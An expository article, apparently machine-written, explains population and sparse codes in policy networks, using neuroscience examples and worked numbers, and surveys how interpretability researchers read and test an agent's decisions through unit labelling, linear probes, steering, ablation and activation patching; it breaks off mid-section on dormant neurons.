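# Population codes and sparse codes in neural network policies, and how an agent's decisions can be read from them

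## What is the difference between a population code and a sparse code in a policy network?

A policy network is a neural network that maps an agent's observations to actions, or to a probability for each available action. For example, it might map an image of a maze to the agent's next move. Between observation and action, the network computes many intermediate numbers, which must encode the quantities the decision depends on, such as where the agent is, where the goal is and which way to turn. In a population code, many of these numbers jointly encode a quantity, and no single one is enough to read it. In a sparse code, most of the numbers are at or near zero at any moment. These are different properties, so a code can have both, although the two terms are often presented as opposites.

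### From observation to action

A unit, also called a neuron or node, is one number computed inside the network. Usually it is a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before, plus a constant, passed through a simple function. One common function replaces every negative value with zero, so a unit can be exactly silent. Convolutional networks, which suit images and grids, compute the same feature at every position, and the resulting map of numbers is a channel: a channel for walls would hold high values wherever there is a wall. In a network that chooses among a few discrete actions, the last layer gives each action a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

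p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. This procedure does not normally specify whether a single unit should encode the goal, or which one. An observer who wants to know where the agent is heading must therefore first find out how the network encodes the goal. Neuroscientists have long had the same problem with brains, and most of the vocabulary for describing these codes comes from them.

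### Grandmother cells and population vectors

Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, define a neural code as what determines the pattern of activity for each item of information. At one extreme, every item has its own cell. Jerome Lettvin coined the term "grandmother cell" in a lecture at MIT in 1969 to mock this idea. In his story, retold by Barwich (2019) in *The Value of Failure in Science*, a neurosurgeon removes the cells that hold a patient's memory of his mother. The man still understands the concept "mother" but has lost all associations with his own, and the neurosurgeon moves on to study "grandmother cells". At about the same time, the Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed something similar, which he called gnostic units. Ensemble coding, the rival idea, represents a grandmother as a pattern across many cells, each of which also takes part in the patterns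 for other people.

Recordings from human patients later turned up cells that resembled Lettvin's but did not respond exclusively to one person or object. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that units in that region responded on average to only 1–3% of the pictures shown, and that one unit in the hippocampus fired 45% of its spikes in a session in response to a picture of Stonehenge. But Barwich notes that cells that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. If a cell responded to even 1% of the ten thousand people, places and objects that a person might know, it would respond to a hundred of them. The researchers who made the recordings called the code sparse and explicitly denied that it was a grandmother-cell code.

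The classic population code comes from the motor cortex. Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues trained a monkey to move a handle from a central light to one of eight lights on a circle around it, and recorded single cells as it did so. Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding*, review the results. In about 75% of the cells that were active during the movements, the firing rate varied in an orderly way with direction: highest for one preferred direction, and lower the further the movement departed from it. *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* gives the usual formula for such a cell,

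f(θ) = b + k cos(θ − θ_PD)

where θ_PD is the preferred direction, b the mean rate and k the extra firing at the peak. A cell of this kind fires at the same rate for two different directions, one on either side of its peak, so its rate alone leaves the direction open. Georgopoulos's group resolved this by drawing an arrow for each cell along its preferred direction, as long as the cell was active, and adding up the arrows. The sum, called the population vector, predicted the direction of the arm with high accuracy. The cosine was a simplification, since later work found narrower curves, 16% of them with two peaks. The same cells also varied with speed, arm position and other things, which makes any one of them harder still to read alone.

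The medicinal leech does something similar with four cells when it bends away from a touch on its side. Each body segment has four pressure-sensitive cells with cosine-shaped responses, whose peaks are spaced evenly around the body wall. Tsytsarev and colleagues report that the spike counts of these four cells could locate the touch to within 3% of a full circle, or about 11 degrees, whereas the bend was accurate only to about 29 degrees. To rule out the simpler possibility that the most active cell alone determines the bend, William Kristan and his coauthors stimulated two of the cells at once, and the leech bent as the vector sum predicted.

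### Four units and a heading

The leech's arrangement carries over almost unchanged to an artificial network. Suppose a policy network has to carry a heading θ, with 0 degrees for east and 90 for north, and one of its layers has four units with preferred headings θ_i of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each unit's activity is the cosine of the angle between its preferred heading and the actual one, cut off at zero:

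a_i = max(0, cos(θ − θ_i))

| Heading | 0° unit | 90° unit | 180° unit | 270° unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| −30° | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a heading of 30 degrees, the vector sum is 0.87 × (1, 0) + 0.50 × (0, 1) = (0.87, 0.50), which points at 30 degrees. The 0-degree unit alone cannot distinguish +30 from −30 degrees, because its activity is 0.87 for both. Four preferred directions at right angles are enough for steering, as in the brain model in *The Importance of Lateral Connections in the Parietal Cortex*, which moves a simulated hand by the vector sum of four such neurons.

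The network needs no special machinery to use this code, because every later layer already computes weighted sums. For example, the score for "go east" could be the 0-degree unit minus the 180-degree unit, and the score for "go north" the 90-degree unit minus the 270-degree unit, with west and south as their negatives. At a heading of 30 degrees, the softmax then gives east a probability of 0.47, north 0.33, south 0.12 and west 0.08, which is about right for a heading a little north of east.

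A local code would instead use 36 units, one for every ten degrees, and only the 30-degree unit would be active at that heading. An observer could read the heading by finding the active unit. However, *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues, 2019) points out that N units used this way can represent at most N situations, whereas a dense code with M levels of activity per unit can represent up to M^N. Four units with ten distinguishable levels could in principle take 10,000 patterns, compared with four for the local code, although the four-unit heading code uses only a small fraction of those patterns because a single angle determines all four activities. The four-unit code also lets learning carry over between nearby headings. A network that learns what to do at 30 degrees has learned most of what it needs at 40, since the same two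 units are active in similar proportions. With one unit per heading, it has learned nothing about 40. A table in Földiák's *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* lists very fast learning for local codes, but no generalisation and no tolerance of faults.

The two codes also respond differently to damage. Silencing the 30-degree unit in the local code makes the agent lose only that heading. In the population code, silencing the 90-degree unit distorts every heading on the northern half of the circle and none on the southern half. A heading of 30 degrees then reads as 0, 120 reads as 180, and due north leaves no arrow. At a heading of 30 degrees, the probability of going north falls from 0.33 to 0.21, so the agent's behaviour shifts without collapsing. The other three units do not make up for the loss, because each depends only on the layer before. Crickets have a comparable system of cells for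 wind direction, and *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* reports that the remaining cells there also keep their firing rates when an experimenter kills one of them.

### Two properties, four kinds of code

"Sparse versus population-coded" combines the question of how many units are active with the question of whether one unit stands for one thing. The literature makes the two easy to confuse. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* uses a standard measure of sparseness from 0 to 1 and describes the upper end as a "local code", in which a single neuron is active for each stimulus. But the last row of the heading table also has a single active unit, and the code is the same population code as before, so counting the active units on one input cannot show what any of them stands for.

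Psychologists who defend single-cell codes define them by what each unit represents, not by how many units are active. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes Jeffrey Bowers, who says that in a localist scheme a given unit codes for one familiar thing, does not directly contribute to coding anything else, and has an output that an observer can interpret by itself. Few or many such units could be active together, so a code can be localist or not and sparse or not, which gives four combinations.

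| | One unit suffices to read the quantity | Only a combination of units suffices |
|---|---|---|
| **Few units active** | 36 units, one per ten degrees of heading; one is active | 100 units, with a different pair for each goal; two are active |
| **Many units active** | A unit each for speed, fuel, battery heat and distance to the wall; nearly all are above zero | The four heading units without the cut-off: 0.87, 0.50, −0.87, −0.50 |

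In the pair code, each goal is represented by two active units. A hundred units form 4,950 different pairs, so the layer can represent 4,950 goals with only 2% of its units active, which makes the code very sparse. Each unit belongs to 99 pairs, however, so an observer who sees that unit 12 is active has only narrowed the goal down to 99 candidates. As with the heading, the combination of active units identifies the goal. The pair code also has trouble representing two goals at once. If units 3, 5, 7 and 9 are all active, the goals could be 3–7 and 5–9, or 3–5 and 7–9, or 3–9 and 5–7. According to Földiák, a local code can hold any number of items at the same time, a sparse code several, and a dense code only one. The dashboard in the lower left of the table is possible because many single-meaning units can be active together in a local code.

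The same ambiguity underlies a dispute over the human recordings. A code can be sparse without being a population code, but a published commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science* wrongly assumes that sparse coding is a form of population coding. It argues that, by definition, no single neuron in a population code has a meaning, so cells with a recognisable meaning cannot belong to a sparse code. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a possibility that the commentary omits, in which the cells in a small assembly each respond explicitly to the same concept and mostly stay silent otherwise. Such a code is sparse and, to the extent that its cells are selective, also localised, with several cells for the same concept. Experiments have to establish how selective the cells are, and the Aniston and Kudrow cells suggest that their selectivity is imperfect.

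Whether a code is localised also depends on the quantity being read. In the four-unit code, no single unit gives the heading, but the 0-degree unit alone gives how far east the heading points, as long as it points at least partly east. The same is true of coloured shapes, an example Anthropic borrows from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in its discussion of distributed representations. If one unit represents "red" and another "triangle", each property can be read from a single unit, but reading "red triangle" requires both units.

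Some quantities that bear on a decision can only be read from several neurons together. *What can neuronal populations tell us about cognition?* (Arandia-Romero, Nogueira and colleagues, 2017) discusses models in which two neurons accumulate evidence for two options and the more active neuron determines the choice. Confidence in the choice depends on the gap between their firing rates. In the paper's example, the winning neuron ends at the same rate in an easy choice and a hard one, so recording only that neuron would not distinguish them. The last layer of a policy network is similar. Each unit there stands for one action, which is as localised as a code can be, but the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A score of 2 for "go north" can therefore mean near-certainty or near-indifference, depending on the other scores.

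### Neighbouring terms

"Sparse" can also describe a network's weights or a task's rewards. Sparse weights are mostly zero, but a network with sparse weights can still have nearly all its units active. Rewards are sparse when the agent rarely receives them, as in a maze that gives a reward only at the exit. Dormant units, whose activity is near zero for almost all inputs, can make a layer's code look sparser than it is. If 90 of a layer's 100 units are dormant and the other ten are active on every input, only a tenth of the layer is ever active, but those ten units form a dense code.

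"Sparse coding" is also the name of a theory that the brain represents an image as a weighted sum of learned components, with most weights near zero. Beyeler and colleagues warn that sparsely active cells do not show that a brain area implements it. They cite the primary visual cortex, the theory's best-known success, where recent evidence suggests that activity is less sparse than researchers had thought.

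Several other terms come from the study of artificial networks. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a quantity, such as the heading, from a layer's activations; neuroscientists call it a linear decoder. An ablation removes the activity of chosen units or channels in a running network to see how behaviour changes. A saliency map shows how strongly each part of the input influences the network's output. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature will have one meaning even where the units do not. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*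 (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that established measures of how interpretable such features are did not correlate with one another in the image models tested, which is a reason for caution about that hope.

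## How is a decision read from each kind of code, and how is the reading checked?

A trained policy network contains thousands of numbers, with no indication of which code they follow. If a single unit or channel carries the goal, an observer can find it, label it and read the goal from it directly, but if the goal is spread over many units, the observer has to train a linear probe to combine them. Both methods show that the network's activity correlates with some quantity, but not that the agent's choices depend on it. To test whether they do, the observer has to change the activity while the network runs and watch what the agent does, though these interventions can also mislead.

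### Labelling a single unit

To read a localised code, the observer lets the agent play many episodes and records every unit's activity at every step, along with facts about the environment that might matter, such as where the goal was and which way the agent went next. The observer then matches units to facts, either by looking at the observations that make a unit most active and guessing what they have in common, or by choosing a fact and scoring how well each unit tracks it. For a yes-or-no fact, a simple score is the difference between the unit's average activity when the fact is true and when it is false. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) discusses this score among several for language models. Once a unit has a label, reading it takes no further computation. For an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, *Path Channels and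 Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reads the plan directly from labelled channels, without the probes that earlier studies needed.

Guessing what a unit represents from its strongest responses is risky. Gurnee and colleagues describe a language-model unit that responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". But across 10 billion words and word fragments, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 would have thought the unit had one odd but clear meaning.

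A better test uses all of the unit's activity. Precision is the share of the unit's active moments at which the quantity is present, and recall is the share of the quantity's occurrences at which the unit is active. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

High recall with low precision suggests that the unit stands for something broader than its label, or for several things. For example, a maze unit labelled "key to the left" might respond to any object on the left. High precision with low recall suggests that the unit stands for something narrower than its label. Even a good F1 score depends on which comparison examples the observer chose. Gurnee and colleagues tested a unit that scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too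 rare in the comparison text to lower the score.

This procedure misses any quantity that has no unit of its own. It also cannot separate quantities that always occurred together in the recorded episodes. If the goal was always in the top right corner, a unit for "goal" and a unit for "top right corner" look identical, and telling them apart requires episodes with the goal elsewhere.

### Training a probe on many units

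The procedure for a population code needs the same recordings, but the observer has to choose in advance which quantity to look for. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied this procedure to a Sokoban agent on an 8-by-8 board. They guessed that a planning agent would track, for each square, the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. The five possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The labels came from the agent's later behaviour, so the researchers could fill them in only after an episode had ended.

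They ran the agent for 3,000 episodes to collect training data and for 1,000 episodes on other levels to test the result. Each layer they probed holds 32 numbers per square, one for each channel. The probe multiplies these numbers by a set of weights for each answer and adds them up,

score_k = w_k · h

where h is the list of 32 numbers and w_k the weights for answer k. With five answers, the probe has 160 weights. Training adjusts them until the correct answer tends to get the highest score. To read the plan, the researchers applied the finished probe to every square of a new board and drew an arrow wherever the winning answer was a direction. Because the agent never pushes a box off most squares, a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore computed F1 separately for each answer and averaged the five results.

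A probe needs more training data as the number of units it reads grows. Arandia-Romero and colleagues give a rule of thumb from neuroscience of about five examples per unit and per class. With five classes, a probe would need 800 examples for 32 units and 51,200 for all 2,048 units in one layer of the Sokoban network. Successive steps of an episode are nearly identical, so they provide less information than the same number of independent examples. If neighbouring steps are split between the training and test data, the probe can also score well by recognising the episode. Testing on whole episodes that the probe has never seen avoids this.

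A score means little without something to compare it with. Bush and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the raw picture of the board, and the probes on the network's activity did far better. Other studies use a network with random weights, because, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes, even random features retain a good deal of information about the input. A further control, from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), is to train the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising. The difference is called selectivity:

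selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, and most of its success could come from memorizing labels. In that paper's experiments on the language model ELMo, a probe on one layer predicted parts of speech about as accurately as a probe on a random representation, but with much higher selectivity. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this difference. Belinkov adds that the method suits properties of individual words, but that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences. The same difficulty arises with an agent's observations, because they rarely repeat exactly.

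Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a sufficiently powerful probe can recover anything computable from the input. If a layer kept a copy of the maze, such a probe could solve the maze and output the shortest path, whether or not the agent had worked it out. Belinkov, however, cites an argument for using the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information a layer contains. A linear probe is better for reading a decision, because the next layer of the network also begins with weighted sums and can directly use whatever a linear probe finds.

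A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a network does not represent something. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried to use a linear probe to detect when their agent was pacing in a circle. The probe reached an F1 of 31.0%, against 12.8% for always answering yes, and they took this to suggest that the network does not represent pacing. But the probe would also have done poorly if the network represented pacing in a code that a weighted sum of activations cannot read.

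A successful probe may be adding up other quantities. Taufeeque and colleagues also probed for the network's estimate of its future reward. A probe on the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance, depending on the layer, while probes on individual squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%. Probing only each channel's average over the board explained nearly as much as probing the whole board. Their explanation is that the probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent was going to step on, since each step reduces the reward, rather than reading a separate estimate of value.

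A probe's score can also show how settled a decision is. Arandia-Romero and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys judged the direction of a moving pattern. A linear decoder divided neural activity into two regions, one for each choice, and the distance from the boundary showed on which trials an animal had changed its mind. In another experiment, researchers trained a decoder on trials with a single offer and used it to follow a monkey's deliberation between two offers. This method relies on the assumption that the brain represents an offer the same way in both situations, which the experimenters had not tested. Training a probe on mazes with one goal and then applying it to mazes with two relies on the same assumption.

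### One unit against the whole layer

To find out which code a network uses for a quantity, an observer can compare the best single unit with a probe on the whole layer. The code is probably localised if the unit does almost as well as the probe, and probably spread over several units if it does much worse. Gurnee and colleagues also tested intermediate sizes by training probes limited to at most k units, with k decreasing from 256 to 1. For the phrase "social security", they found three units that each responded to many other things, but whose sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they examined.

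The result depends heavily on the label, because a code can be localised for one quantity but not for another. The four heading units from the previous section are an example, assuming the agent's headings are spread evenly around the circle.

| Quantity labelled | Best single unit | Probe on all four units |
|---|---|---|
| Is the heading northward or southward? | 100% | 100% |
| In which quadrant is the heading? | 50% | 100% |

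The 90-degree unit is active for every northward heading and silent for every southward one, so its activity is enough to tell north from south. Identifying the quadrant takes two units, because one alone leaves two quadrants equally likely. At a heading of 30 degrees, a probe that scores each quadrant by adding the activities of its two neighbouring units gives north-east 1.37 and south-east 0.87.

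A large gap can also arise when every unit has a clear meaning, as with the units for "red" and "triangle" in the previous section. Gurnee and colleagues call this composition. Their example is a label for living female soccer players in a model with separate units for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". A label might also cover several narrower ones, as "athlete" would if each sport had its own unit. An observer can check for this, because only one of those units would be active for any one athlete. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that if this is ruled out, the label could still be a combination of finer features. The observer has to guess those features and test each one separately.

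With too little training data, a probe on a large layer does badly on new episodes, which shrinks the gap between its score and the best single unit's, whatever the code. A gap between two poor scores is also uninformative. Among thousands of units, some will match the labels by chance, so the observer should choose the best unit on one set of episodes and score it on another. Other units may duplicate the chosen one, and a probe limited to one unit will miss them, so Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the chosen unit and repeating the search until no useful units are left.

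In a convolutional network, the comparison can also be made across positions, which is easy to confuse with comparing units. Bush and colleagues found that a probe on a square and its eight neighbours did barely better than a probe on the square alone, so the plan for a square is located at that square. But the smaller probe still combined 32 channels, so we can't tell from this result whether one channel would have been enough.

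### Information that the network does not use

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who recovers a word from the ripples that block letters make when they fall into a pond. This might work with good enough equipment, but it would not show that the pond represents the word. Belinkov describes similar experiments in which researchers trained models on data where some property was the same in every example, and so useless for the task. A probe could still learn to predict that property from the models' activity.

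A network with three units shows how this can happen. It comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, and takes a number x as its input:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

A probe on h₁ perfectly predicts x and therefore the output. But h₁ has a weight of zero in the output, so changing it has no effect on the output. A policy network can likewise encode the colour of the walls, or even a good route to the exit, without using that information to choose actions.

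According to Millière and Buckner, mainstream philosophical theories say that a pattern of activity represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can be wrong. An ordinary probe tests only whether the information is there. For an agent, the other two requirements would mean that when the units for the goal point to the wrong corner, the agent goes to the wrong corner. Prediction and influence can differ in practice, as in the main Sokoban tests by Taufeeque and colleagues, where three of the four probes predicted the agent's moves far better than they could steer them.

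### Steering the agent along a probe's direction

If the network uses what the probe reads, then changing the activity so that the probe gives a different answer should change the agent's behaviour to match. Taufeeque and colleagues do this by raising the score of the answer they want to a target a, with the smallest possible change to the activity:

h′ = h + p × max(0, a − h·p) / |p|²

Here h is the activity before the change, p is the probe's weights for the desired answer, h·p is the current score, and |p|² is the sum of the squared weights. A change at right angles to p would not affect the score, so the smallest change runs entirely along p. Adding t × p raises the score by t × |p|², so t is the gap between the target and current scores divided by |p|². If the score has already reached the target, the max term is zero and the activity stays the same.

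Suppose that a layer has two units, with p = (3, 4), h = (1, 0) and a = 8. The current score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, which is 5 short of the target. The sum of the squared weights is 25, so t = 5/25 = 0.2 and

h′ = (1, 0) + 0.2 × (3, 4) = (1.6, 0.8)

The new score is 3 × 1.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 8, as intended. Bush and colleagues used a simpler edit, h + p, which here gives (4, 4) and a score of 28. With a localised code, p has a single weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the formula raises that unit to a if it is below a.

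When the probe has several answers, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the others to zero. They had to find the target score by trial, because a score that was too low left the agent's behaviour unchanged and one that was too high made it move at random. A change in behaviour therefore supports the probe's reading only if it is the change that the probe's label predicts and it occurs more often than with an arbitrary edit of the same size. To make this comparison, Bush and colleagues repeated their interventions with random directions scaled to a similar length.

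An edit that has only a weak effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may not use the quantity, or the edit may have reached only part of the code. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time, and they suspect that activity for other squares on the board still carried the old plan and contradicted the new one.

### Removing units

Ablation seems the more direct test, and it works best when one unit carries one quantity and has no copies. If two units both carry the goal and the next layer uses whichever is more active, removing either one changes nothing, and someone who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence from language models that some normally inactive components become active when an experimenter removes another, which also hides the removed component's role.

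Gurnee and colleagues found units in language models that respond to French text. Fixing one of them at zero raised the prediction error on French by 8% in a model with about 12,000 units, but removing one in a model with about 524,000 units raised it by only 0.2%. The unit in the larger model may have had many partial substitutes, or it may never have mattered much. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautiously concludes that we can infer little about such a unit's causal importance from finding it in a large model. Silencing the suspected substitutes together would help distinguish the two explanations.

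Silencing a unit by setting it to zero can mislead, because zero may be a meaningful value or an abnormal one. In an agent with one unit for its fuel level, zero means an empty tank. Silencing that unit supplies a false reading rather than removing the information about fuel, and the agent may turn back to refuel. If a unit normally stays between 4 and 6, setting it to zero puts the later layers in a state that never arose in training, and what the agent does then may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. A common alternative is mean ablation, which sets the unit to its average over many episodes. This is usually closer to a normal state, though a unit that is always either 0 or 10 may average 5, a value it never takes.

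In a population code, damaging a unit also affects everything else it helps encode. Silencing the 90-degree heading unit distorted half the circle, and silencing a unit that helps encode the goal, the walls and the agent's speed would disturb all three. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that interventions which replace whole units cannot isolate quantities spread over overlapping sets of units.

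One solution is to remove a direction instead of a unit. In the two-unit example, subtracting p × (h·p)/|p|² from h gives (0.64, −0.48), which has a score of exactly zero, and leaves everything at right angles to p unchanged. A single removal may leave other traces of the same quantity. Iterative nullspace projection, which Millière and Buckner describe, therefore trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats until the linear information is gone. If the agent then does worse at the task, it was probably using that information. The false reading can remain a problem, since a score of zero may itself represent a value that the later layers use.

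### Swapping activity between episodes

Activation patching uses values recorded in another run instead of invented ones. The observer runs the agent in a maze with the goal in the north-east and stores the activity of some part of the network. The observer then runs the agent in the same maze with the goal in the south-west, replacing that part's activity with the stored values. If the agent now heads north-east, the part carries the goal's location and the later layers use it. The two mazes should differ only in the goal's location, because the patch also transfers the effects of any other difference.

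For a population code, the observer can swap only the amount of activity along one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activity in maze B is

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) × v

This leaves everything else the units carry unchanged. But Makelov and colleagues showed that such a swap can have the expected effect through a pathway the network does not normally use. In their three-unit network, suppose the input is 1 and the observer patches in activity from a run with input 5.

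| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, no patch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, h₃ patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, h₁ and h₂ both patched | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, patched along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Patching h₃ changes the output because the signal runs through h₃. The diagonal patch gives the same output although h₃ stays at 1. The runs differ in h₁, which has no influence on the output, and the diagonal patch turns part of that difference into activity in h₂, which is always zero in normal runs but has a strong connection to the output. The patch therefore opens a dormant route, although its effect on the output makes it look as if the observer has found where the network stores x. A method that searches for directions with a large effect on the output is especially likely to find such routes.

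A direction is suspect if swapping it changes behaviour far more than swapping the whole component that contains it. In the table, replacing both h₁ and h₂ with their values from the other run has no effect, because h₂ is zero in both runs. Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They swapped the information about which name came first and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell. Swapping a direction in one layer reduced the preference by 46.7%, but swapping that entire layer component strengthened it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no influence on the output, the reduction dropped to 13.5%. A direction in the running total to which all the layers add their results did much better.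 Swapping it reduced the preference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole total, and the reduction was still 127.5% after the same removal.

Researchers disagree about whether every dormant route is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer turns the diagonal into the faithful direction. They consider GPT-2 different because a rotation there would have to mix separate components of the model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a reply by Wu and colleagues that such effects can still be meaningful. They may be meaningful to someone who only wants to steer an agent, since the edit works by whatever route, but they don't show how the agent decides without interference, because the network never produces them by itself. *Whose Effect Is It?* adds that small edits do not solve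 the problem, because a swap along a learned direction can activate a dormant route even though it is never larger than the natural difference between the two runs.

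## How sparse is the activity of trained agents?

Measuring how often units are active requires only recordings, whereas scoring units against labels or training a probe on them requires guessing in advance what the network might represent. In one comparison, the visual network of an agent trained by reinforcement learning was sparser than copies of the same network trained for other purposes. But some of the sparsity in trained agents comes from units that have stopped responding to anything, and an observer may not be able to interpret even a highly selective unit on its own.

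### Lifetime sparsity, population sparsity and dimensionality

Lifetime sparsity measures how selective a single unit is. If r is the unit's response to each of n inputs, and the sums run over those inputs, then

s = [1 − (Σr)² / (n Σr²)] / [1 − 1/n]

| Responses to four inputs | Σr | Σr² | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | 8 | 64 | 1 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | 22 | 0.36 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 16 | 0 |

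In the middle row, the numerator is 1 − 64/(4 × 22) = 0.27, and dividing it by 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 gives 0.36. Doubling every response leaves the index unchanged, but adding a constant lowers it. For example, adding 2 to each of the responses 0, 0, 0 and 8 lowers the index from 1 to 0.57, although the unit still responds most to the same input. A unit that never responds has no index, because the formula divides zero by zero.

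Population sparsity measures how sparsely a group of units responds to a single input. The same formula applies if r is the responses of n units, but a simpler measure is the share of units at zero, averaged over inputs. Population sparsity can differ from lifetime sparsity. For example, if one unit in a layer of four is equally active on every input and the other three are always silent, 75% of the layer is silent on every input, but the active unit has a lifetime sparsity of 0.

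Dimensionality measures how many independent ways a layer's activity varies. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining variation, and so on. If μ stands for the variance along each direction (an eigenvalue of the layer's covariance matrix), the participation ratio is

PR = (Σμ)² / Σμ²

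For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 36/18 = 2. Another common measure is the number of components needed to cover 85% of the variance, which here is 3, since the first two cover only 83%. Neither measure gives the number of quantities that the layer represents. For example, the four heading units from the first section represent only one angle, but their participation ratio is about 2.7 when headings are spread evenly around the circle.

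### The visual network of a virtual rodent

*Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021) used these measures to compare eight copies of one vision network, each trained differently. The network turns a 64-by-64-pixel colour image into 128 numbers. One copy belonged to an agent trained by reinforcement learning to control the body of a virtual rodent. The rodent had four tasks: crawling out of an uneven valley, jumping over gaps, finding orbs in a maze, and tapping an orb twice with a set interval between taps.

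The other copies learned from images that this agent had collected. Four kinds had supervised training to predict the reward, the current task, the rodent's orientation, or all three. Three kinds had unsupervised training, two to reconstruct the image and one to judge whether two images were consecutive frames. The researchers also included untrained copies with random weights.

Lindsay and colleagues recorded four layers, R1 to R4, while each network processed 2,048 test images, 512 from each task. The units of the reinforcement-learning network were more selective than those of the other networks, particularly in R3 and R4. From R2 onwards, most pairs of images produced uncorrelated or negatively correlated patterns of activity in this network, whereas many of the same pairs produced fairly similar patterns in the network trained to recognise the task. They suggest that reinforcement learning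 may produce sparse activity as a way of telling visual situations apart.

Its dimensionality was also high, particularly after R1. The differences at R4, the layer of 128 units, were large:

| What the network learned to do | Numbers in its output | Components for 85% of the variance at R4 |
|---|---|---|
| Control the rodent (reinforcement) | 38 | 22 |
| Reconstruct the image (standard autoencoder) | 12,288 | 10.67 |
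| Reconstruct the image (variational autoencoder) | 12,288 | 8 |
| Predict reward, task and orientation | 8 | 7 |
| Recognise consecutive frames | 1 | 5.33 |
| Predict the task | 4 | 4.33 |
| Predict the orientation | 3 | 3.67 |
| Predict the reward | 1 | 1.33 |

The supervised networks used about as many dimensions as their outputs required. The untrained networks also had high dimensionality at R4, so supervised and unsupervised training must have reduced it. The reinforcement-learning network may therefore have kept dimensions that the others lost, without gaining any.

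The main weakness of the comparison is that it included only one reinforcement-learning network, but three of each other kind. The three networks of each kind represented the images in very similar ways, so a different random start would probably not have changed their results. How much reinforcement-learning networks vary is unknown. The training also differed in more than its objective, because Lindsay and colleagues took the rodent's finished weights from an earlier project but trained the other networks themselves, with a penalty on large weights.

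The result describes only part of the policy. The visual network passes its 128 numbers to recurrent layers, which also receive information about the rodent's body and choose its movements. When the researchers trained new networks to predict those movements, networks given only vision did very badly, while information about the body explained about 40% of the variance. A network that received both learned to silence its visual part. The researchers conclude that the agent uses vision over longer periods, to identify goals and plan. The sparse activity is therefore in the part of the agent that recognises its situation, and the layers that choose its movements could use a different code.

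### Units that have stopped responding

A unit can be silent most of the time because it responds to only a few kinds of input or because it no longer works. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative. If the sum is negative for every input, the unit receives no gradient, so its weights stop changing and it usually stays silent.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each unit a score that compares it with the rest of its layer:

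score = unit's mean absolute activity / average of that mean over all units in the layer

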